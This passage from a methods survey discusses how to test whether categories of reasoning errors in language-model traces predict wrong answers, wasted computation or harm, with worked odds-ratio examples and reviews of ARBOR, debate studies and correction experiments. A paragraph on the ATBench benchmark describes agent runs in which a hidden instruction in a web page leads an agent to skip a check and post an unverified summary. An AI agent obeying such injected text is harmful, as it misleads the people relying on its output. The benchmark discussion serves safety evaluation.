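Looking only at disagreements misses cases where all the models make the same mistake. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how common this is. Nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but independent errors would produce fewer than one such pair on average. The models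 all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. The sample deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed about, so some of these "errors" are debatable.

A standard formula converts the overlap into a number of independent votes. With k models and an average correlation r between their errors, it is

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

Here r was 0.39, so nine models were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Mixing models from different companies helps a little, but their errors are still correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.24 across different models, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two copies of one model that differed only in the random seed used in training. Its ten models were worth only about 3.5 independent votes.

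Agreement between models is weak evidence that a category is sound. In the TRAIL test, pairs of models reached kappas of 0.59 to 0.79 with each other on the specific categories, but each model reached only 0.30 to 0.33 with the experts. The models had discussed their labels first, which raised their agreement with each other. They may also share assumptions that no discussion would reveal. For example, if they all call rounding 2.5 pens up to 3 "careless", they will agree perfectly on a label that the trace can't support.

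People should therefore also check some of the labels that all the models agree on. If the error rate were the same as in Kohli's test, a sample of 100 unanimous labels would contain about nine mistakes, and reviewing only the disagreements would miss all of them.

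## Testing whether categories predict harm

Many errors don't prevent a correct final answer. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of the solutions that correctly answered the easiest problems and 51.8% of those that correctly answered the hardest. The pen trace is another example. ProcessBench doesn't show which kinds of error tend to be harmless, because its annotators recorded only the location of the first error.

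To test whether a category predicts harm, researchers first have to say what they mean by harm. There are at least three candidates:

- Wrong answer: the trace ends in an incorrect result.
- Wasted computation: the model spends tokens on work that contributes nothing, or runs out of tokens before it answers.
- Damage to a person: somebody who relies on the answer or the reasoning loses money, time or health.

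A category can predict one of these harms and not the others. A model that checks 7 × 3 twenty times wastes computation but gets the right answer. The tax claim in the pen trace could harm only a reader.

The simplest test is to ask annotators whether an error contributed to a wrong answer. Smink (2026), in *Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning*, did this for scoping errors, in which a model attaches a number to the wrong thing, such as the wrong year or population. These errors appeared in 44.7% of fact-checking traces and 26.8% of question-answering traces. Annotators judged that 35.3% of them contributed to a wrong answer in fact-checking and 81.8% in question answering. By that measure, scoping errors contributed to a wrong answer in roughly 16% of fact-checking traces (0.447 × 0.353) and 22% of question-answering traces, although they were less common in question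 answering.

The weakness of this method is that annotators have to imagine how the trace would have ended without the error. Someone who knows that the answer is wrong and has just found a mistake will readily conclude that the mistake caused the wrong answer.

### Odds ratios and difficulty

A comparison between traces with and without a label doesn't depend on anyone's imagination. The usual measure is the odds ratio. The odds of a wrong answer are the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. Suppose 100 traces have a certain label and 100 don't:

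| | Wrong | Right | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Unlabelled | 30 | 70 | 0.43 |

The odds ratio is (60/40) ÷ (30/70) = 3.5. A value of 1 would mean no association, and a value below 1 would mean that labelled traces are wrong less often. Labelled traces here are twice as likely to be wrong (60% against 30%), not 3.5 times as likely.

Odds ratios are useful when failures are rare, because researchers can collect extra failures without changing the ratio. If they keep all the wrong traces above but only a random half of the right ones, the odds become 60/20 and 30/35, and the ratio is still 3.5. But the share of traces with the label that are wrong rises from 60% to 75%.

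The association may still have nothing to do with the error. Here are the same 200 traces split by difficulty:

| Problems | Labelled (wrong/right) | Unlabelled (wrong/right) | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 4/16 | 16/64 | 1 |
| Hard | 56/24 | 14/6 | 1 |

Whether or not a trace has the label, 20% of answers to easy problems and 70% of answers to hard problems are wrong. The ratio of 3.5 arises only because 80 of the 100 labelled traces come from hard problems, compared with 20 of the unlabelled ones. Difficulty confounds the comparison because it makes both the label and a wrong answer more likely. In this example, there is no reason to expect that preventing the error would reduce the number of wrong answers.

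Problem difficulty can seriously confound comparisons of reasoning traces. Hard problems tend to produce longer traces, which give the model more chances to make every kind of error, and they also produce more wrong answers. The best remedy is to compare several attempts at the same problem. Researchers can also adjust for trace length, but an error may itself lengthen the trace, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure.

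### ARBOR: eleven kinds of failure

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes both kinds of comparison. It covers 11,718 traces in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved logic-grid puzzles, planning problems such as stacking blocks, and the 24 Game, where the player must make 24 from four numbers.

Their system labels a step by comparing it with what the trace had already established:

1. A language model records what each step does, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, checking a result or rejecting one.
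2. A program adds the step to a tree. Each node holds an intermediate result, and each assumption opens a new branch.
3. Fixed rules compare the step with the tree as it stood before and assign any labels that apply.

In one logic puzzle, the model splits the problem into two cases at step 66. At step 86 it abandons Case 2, which could still have led to the solution. Steps 87 and 88 rederive the result of step 68 in different words, and step 90 contradicts the assumption behind Case 1. The model changes direction again at step 113, but this doesn't count as an error under the rules because it has just ruled out Case 1. A detector that looks for words like "alternatively" would treat steps 86 and 113 alike.

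The table gives the odds ratio for a wrong answer for each of the 11 subtypes. The "similar traces" column adjusts for task and trace length. The "same problem" column compares attempts at the same problem, using the 785 problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Both columns leave out traces that ran out of tokens.

| Subtype | What the model does | Similar traces | Same problem |
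| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Repetition* | | | |
| Re-derivation | derives a result again | 0.98 | 1.49 |
| Derive-after-prune | works from a hypothesis it has rejected | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Redundant re-verification | checks a result again although nothing has changed | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Subgoal churn | sets a subgoal again without progress on it | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| *Underthinking* | | | |
| Branch abandonment | drops a hypothesis that could still succeed | 1.07 | 0.83 |
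| Subgoal abandonment | drops an achievable subgoal for good | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| Post-answer attempt | goes on searching or checking while holding a correct solution | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| *Unsupported deduction* | | | |
| Premature finalization | commits to an answer that the task or its own results contradict | 10.12 | 10.25 |
| Infeasible derivation | derives something its results don't permit | 2.90 | 4.57 |
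| False verdict | records a check that its results contradict | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| False rejection | rejects a workable hypothesis for a false reason | 0.87 | 1.03 |

Unsupported deduction as a whole has an odds ratio of 4.68, but the fine categories within it range from 0.87 to 10.12. The fine categories are therefore much more informative than the broad one for predicting wrong answers.

Problem difficulty clearly affects the association between error categories and harm, but it doesn't always exaggerate it. When traces are compared within the same problem, the odds ratio for false verdicts falls to 1.19 (95% interval 0.93 to 1.56), so there may be no association. The odds ratio for infeasible derivations rises from 2.90 to 4.57. Re-derivation looks harmless across problems but has an odds ratio of 1.49 within them.

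The same error can also look helpful or harmful depending on which count a paper reports. Traces with at least one derive-after-prune step are less likely to end in a wrong answer than similar traces without one (odds ratio 0.66). But traces with more of these steps per 100 steps are more likely to end in a wrong answer (odds ratio 1.19 per standard deviation).

The evidence of harm is strongest for infeasible derivations, because the tree also shows which earlier results an answer builds on. In the 24 Game, 65% of wrong answers built on an infeasible derivation, compared with 1% of right ones. In planning, the figures were 79% and 13%. Part of this link comes from the scoring, since a plan counts as correct only if every action in it is possible. Even so, finding that a wrong answer builds on an error is better evidence of harm than finding the error somewhere in the same trace.

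The labels vary in quality. Four language-processing researchers reviewed 422 flagged steps, some from ARBOR and some from simpler detectors. They confirmed 78% of ARBOR's unsupported deductions, 77% of its post-answer attempts and 64% of its repetitions, but only 32% of its abandonments. Only one person reviewed each step, so agreement between reviewers can't be measured. The reviewers had trouble with abandonment because the text rarely shows whether the abandoned idea could have worked. The program can calculate this from the puzzle, but it may also misidentify what the model was doing. Random labelling errors usually pull an odds ratio towards 1, so the values near 1 for abandonment are weak evidence that giving up on a good idea is harmless.

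The method depends on puzzles whose solutions a program can check. Li and colleagues say it does not cover mathematical proofs, open-ended reasoning or agents' work, because nobody has a comparable rule for deciding whether a line of reasoning in those areas could still succeed.

### Measuring wasted computation

False rejection hardly predicts a wrong answer, but Li and colleagues conclude that it uses a lot of computation. By their measure, the median false rejection accounts for 37.5% of the tokens in its trace. The repetition subtypes each account for under 1%, although their own steps make up slightly more of the text than those of most other subtypes.

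The 37.5% is an upper limit on the waste, because the measure counts every token from the rejection until the model returns to the rejected hypothesis, or to the end of the trace if it never does. The model returned in only about 5% of cases. If it wrongly rejected one method halfway through and then solved the problem efficiently by another, the measure would still count half of the trace.

Among attempts at the same logic puzzles, the median attempt that ran out of tokens had spent 5,065 tokens on dead ends, compared with 2,588 for attempts that finished. Dead ends here are steps that could no longer lead to a correct solution but had none of the error labels. The number of tokens spent on labelled steps differed by only a few hundred between the two groups.

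So most of the extra cost fell outside the 11 categories. Li and colleagues estimate that removing every labelled step would have let only 2% of 441 unfinished attempts reach an answer. A developer trying to reduce costs would need a category for continuing too long with an idea that can't work, even if every step is valid.

### Labels that contain the outcome

Premature finalization has an odds ratio of 10.12 for wrong answers, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is largely because of how they define the label. A trace gets the label when the model commits to an answer that fails the test for a correct answer, and the final answer counts as a commitment. When they counted only premature commitments that the model later revised, the odds ratio fell to 2.11. Within the same problem it was 1.41, with an interval of 0.92 to 2.26.

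Post-answer attempt has the opposite problem: a trace can get this label only after it has reached a correct and complete solution, so it is likely to end well. The odds ratio of 0.08 therefore doesn't mean that further searching protects the answer. About 18% of the traces that ended wrong or unfinished had contained a correct solution at some point. Testing whether it is better to stop would require comparing traces that stopped at a correct solution with traces that reached one and went on.

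A good check is whether an annotator could apply the label without knowing how the trace ended. "Result does not match the written expression" passes this check, but "fails to reach the correct answer" doesn't. Labels defined only for failed runs, such as the critical failure in AgentRx, don't pass either, because a successful run can't receive them.

Even with a suitable definition, annotators who know the outcome may search a failed trace more thoroughly and find more errors in it. Hiding the final answer, as Ovalle and colleagues did for a different purpose, reduces this bias. ARBOR avoids it by having a program apply the same rules to every trace, but some of those rules depend on the puzzle's solution. "False rejection", for instance, applies only if the rejected hypothesis could have succeeded, which a reader may be unable to tell from the trace.

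### Failed and successful debates

Knowledge of the outcome is a particular concern in Pitre and colleagues' comparison of successful and failed debates between models. They took 500 debates with right answers and 2,277 with wrong ones from the same six datasets. The table gives the share of debates with each kind of error.

| Error | Successful | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 0.35 | 0.35 |
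| Tool or evidence use | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Consensus | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Recovery | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Coordination | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Persistent wrong framing (a type of recovery error) | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Premature consensus (a type of consensus error) | 0.20 | 0.71 |

At least one error occurred in 91.2% of the successful debates. Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful and unsuccessful debates differ mainly in whether the agents recover from their mistakes, not in whether they make them. The odds ratio for persistent wrong framing, calculated from these shares, is about 17.

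But the two groups went through different labelling procedures. For successful debates, the instructions didn't give the model annotator the outcome and allowed it to report no errors. For failed debates, they told it to identify what had gone wrong. This difference probably explains why communication errors appeared in 34.6% of the successful debates but only 18.4% of the failed ones. According to the paper, most of these were minor problems that the annotator reported only under the outcome-blind instructions. The same could be true of reasoning errors, so the equal shares of 0.35 don't show that reasoning errors are harmless.

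Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only the large gaps. This is sensible, but a large gap can also result from how a category is defined. "Persistent wrong framing" means that agents keep a flawed interpretation after someone has offered a better one. Agents have usually dropped any such interpretation if a debate ends with the right answer, so the label nearly implies a wrong answer by definition.

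The same paper makes a fairer comparison in an experiment on predicting errors. It used 152 pairs of debates. The two debates in each pair addressed the same question, but one reached the right answer and the other a wrong one, and the annotator didn't know which was which. The researchers also removed the outcome from the definition of "failed recovery after disagreement", which had originally referred to the correct final answer. The new definition applies when nobody examines the substance of the disagreement and the agents either end the debate split or settle it by something like a vote or one side's confidence.

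Premature consensus occurred in 134 of the 304 debates, split almost evenly between right and wrong answers. This means an odds ratio of about 1, compared with about 10 in the first comparison. The other two labels in the experiment, including failed recovery, were also split almost evenly.

We can't tell which change removed the association, because the debates now concerned the same questions, the annotator was blind to the outcome, and the definition of premature consensus had explicit minimum conditions. The labels were also noisy, with two runs of the annotator agreeing on premature consensus with a kappa of only 0.62. This noise would weaken a real association but would hardly reduce an odds ratio from 10 to 1. Agents probably often agree too early on right answers as well as wrong ones, so preventing early agreement may not reduce wrong answers. Persistent wrong framing still needs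 a test of this kind.

### Correcting an error and rerunning the model

Even attempts at the same problem can differ in more than one way. A stronger test is to correct only the erroneous step, have the same model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.

Suppose we apply this test to the pen trace. Correcting the multiplication in step 3 would make the answer wrong. If we instead correct step 1 to "2 pens are free", the model will probably have Maya pay for eight pens and answer $26, as before. By this test, neither error harmed the answer.

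The test needs a control because a model may continue the same trace differently each time. If reruns of a set of wrong traces reach the right answer 50% of the time with the correction and 30% without it, only 20 of those 50 percentage points are due to the correction.

Abdollahi and colleagues ran a correction experiment on models that were predicting the output of Python programs. For each computation error, they wrote the intended calculation in Python, ran it, and gave the model the result along with the correct part of its trace. They then asked the model to finish again. The number of failures fell from 439 to 181, which the paper reports as correcting 58% of the errors. The improvement was similar for all four models. DeepSeek-R1's failures, for example, fell from 155 to 57.

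This is good evidence that wrong calculations caused many of these failures, but the experiment included no rerun without the correction. If 30% of the traces would have come out right anyway, they would account for about 132 of the 258 successes. The experiment also overstates what a calculator would achieve in practice, because a person had already found the error and written the calculation, whereas a model with a calculator has to notice when to use it.

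Some of the 181 remaining failures had further errors, such as a mishandled loop. In others, the model failed to use the correct result or made a new mistake. The experiment covered only computation errors, so it can't show whether they do more damage than, say, indexing errors.

The results were much less encouraging in translation. In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, Bao and Carpuat (2026) had two small models translate 100 English sentences into each of seven languages. They used a language model to check the traces for three kinds of error: misreading the English sentence, contradicting an earlier part of the trace, and deciding on one translation but writing another. In one case, Qwen3-8B translated "a chick's down" into Spanish as *plumilla* (a pen nib) instead of *plumón*. The mistake appeared in the trace and then in the translation.

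The researchers edited the traces in several ways, gave them back to the models, and counted how many of the errors had disappeared from the new translations. Here are the results for Spanish and Urdu:

| Change to the trace | Qwen3, Spanish | Qwen3, Urdu | Ministral 3, Spanish | Ministral 3, Urdu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add "possibly" and advice to check the step | 0% | 0.5% | 54.5% | 20.0% |
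| Remove the step | 6.1% | 0.3% | 61.4% | 41.4% |
| Remove the step and reason again from there | 51.2% | 0.3% | 70.3% | 47.1% |
| Keep the step but explain the error | 20.7% | 0% | 82.2% | 32.4% |
| Use a new trace written with a reference translation | 81.7% | 0.3% | 87.1% | 35.2% |

Removing faulty steps barely changed Qwen3's translations, so those steps apparently had little influence on them. Ministral 3 seems to depend more on its traces, but adding "possibly" removed nearly as many Spanish errors as deleting the step did. Perhaps any rerun would have changed many of its translations. Bao and Carpuat don't report how many errors disappeared when the model received its trace unedited, so readers can't check this.

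The translations also barely improved. Removing the step changed COMET, an automatic quality score that runs roughly from 0 to 1, by less than 0.02 for both models in every language. But giving Qwen3 a trace written with the reference translation raised its Urdu score by 0.107, even though only one of 399 errors counted as resolved. Researchers should therefore measure the outcome they care about as well as whether the error is gone.

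This is partly because some of the reported errors weren't errors, and correcting a step that was already right can't help. Three bilingual annotators per language checked a sample of Qwen3's traces and confirmed 93% of the reported errors in Urdu but only 50% in Spanish. In Urdu, most of the errors were real, and 28 of the 30 translations had a major error in meaning. Correcting single steps still didn't help, possibly because the model's Urdu is too weak.

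Bao and Carpuat don't break down these reruns by kind of error, but their annotators also judged whether each confirmed error was visible in the translation. In Urdu, they judged 44.9% of the misreadings of the English sentence to be visible, compared with 20.2% of the internal contradictions. This is modest but direct evidence that some kinds of error reach the output more often than others.

To compare categories properly, researchers would need to correct errors from each of them under the same conditions:

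1. Sample traces from every category, including traces with right answers, since a correction can also spoil an answer.
2. Correct only the faulty step, without giving away any later result.
3. Continue each trace several times from the corrected step and several times from the original one.
4. Compare the change in right answers across categories.

The results would be averages, since steps with the same label can differ greatly in their effects, as Du and colleagues found.

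### Damage to people

Counts of wrong answers and wasted tokens are poor measures of harm to people, because a wrong film recommendation and a wrong drug dose each count as one wrong answer. Severity needs a separate scale, as it does for human error.

Medicine has had such a scale for decades. The index of the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), an American body, sorts medication errors by what happened to the patient:

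| Category | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| A | no error yet, but circumstances that could cause one |
| B | the error did not reach the patient |
| C | it reached the patient but did no harm |
| D | it reached the patient, who needed monitoring or treatment to rule out or prevent harm |
| E | temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or prolonged one |
| G | permanent harm |
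| H | the patient needed treatment to stay alive |
| I | the error may have contributed to the patient's death |

The kind of error, such as a wrong drug or a wrong dose, is recorded separately from the harm category. In Reason's example, a doctor prescribes 5 mg instead of 0.5 mg. The slip is the same whether the pharmacist notices it (category B) or the patient dies (category I). A hospital can therefore count how often each kind of error leads to category E or worse.

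The index records what happened, which depends partly on luck and on how alert the pharmacist was. For most reasoning traces, the outcome is unknown, or there was none because the trace came from a benchmark, so raters have to estimate the damage. It helps to ask them both how bad it would be if someone acted on the error and how likely that person would be to notice it first. The tax claim in the pen trace would cost a shopper very little, and the shopper would find out at the till. A wrong dose in a long, otherwise careful trace could do far more damage and be much harder to spot.

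Some schemes for model errors mix severity with type, as FaithBench does with its "benign" hallucinations. TRAIL rates impact separately, but once per label, so a mistake with two labels can get two different ratings. Raters should grade each mistake's severity once, before they see its category.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, keep the parts of an unsafe agent run separate. The benchmark contains 1,000 runs, 497 of them unsafe, and each unsafe run has one label for each of three questions:

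- where the risk came from (8 categories, such as a hidden instruction in a web page);
- what the agent did wrong (14 categories);
- what kind of harm followed (10 categories, such as financial, physical or privacy harm).

In one run, a hidden instruction leads the agent to skip a check and post an unverified summary to a chat channel. Labeling errors and harms separately lets researchers test whether skipped checks lead to a different kind of harm than, for example, leaked passwords do. The harm label doesn't record severity, though, so losing a dollar and losing a house would both count as financial harm.

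ATBench also can't show which failures cause which harms in real use, because the researchers' system chose a source of risk, a failure and a harm first, then used language models to write a run that matched. If skipped checks often appear alongside reputational damage in this dataset, that reflects how the system combined them.

Labelling such runs automatically is also difficult. GPT-5.4, no longer OpenAI's newest model, chose the right kind of harm for 30.2% of the unsafe runs and the right failure for only 13.5%. Human reviewers also changed at least one of the benchmark's own labels in 129 of the 497 unsafe runs.

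Evidence from real harm would have to come from incidents, but collections such as the 695 that Wang, Zhu and colleagues analysed leave out the cases where the same error did no damage. Researchers could add a random sample of harmless runs on similar tasks and have annotators label both groups without knowing which is which. The odds ratio would then be valid even though the study would overrepresent incidents. The main obstacle is getting the traces, since an incident report may describe only the outcome.

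In medicine, researchers don't have to wait for incidents, because clinicians could grade the potential harm of errors in model-written traces while other people assign the categories. Suppose the clinicians find that 50 of 200 unsupported claims could seriously harm a patient, compared with 20 of 200 wrong values. The odds ratio is (50/150) ÷ (20/180) = 3, which would be a good reason to deal with unsupported claims first if both kinds of error came from similar cases.

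There is very little evidence so far on harm to people. None of the trace studies described here graded harm to people and compared the grades across categories. The best odds ratios come from one small model solving puzzles, and the correction experiments measured program outputs and translation quality. A team that ranks its categories by danger is therefore relying on its own judgement and should state this in its codebook.
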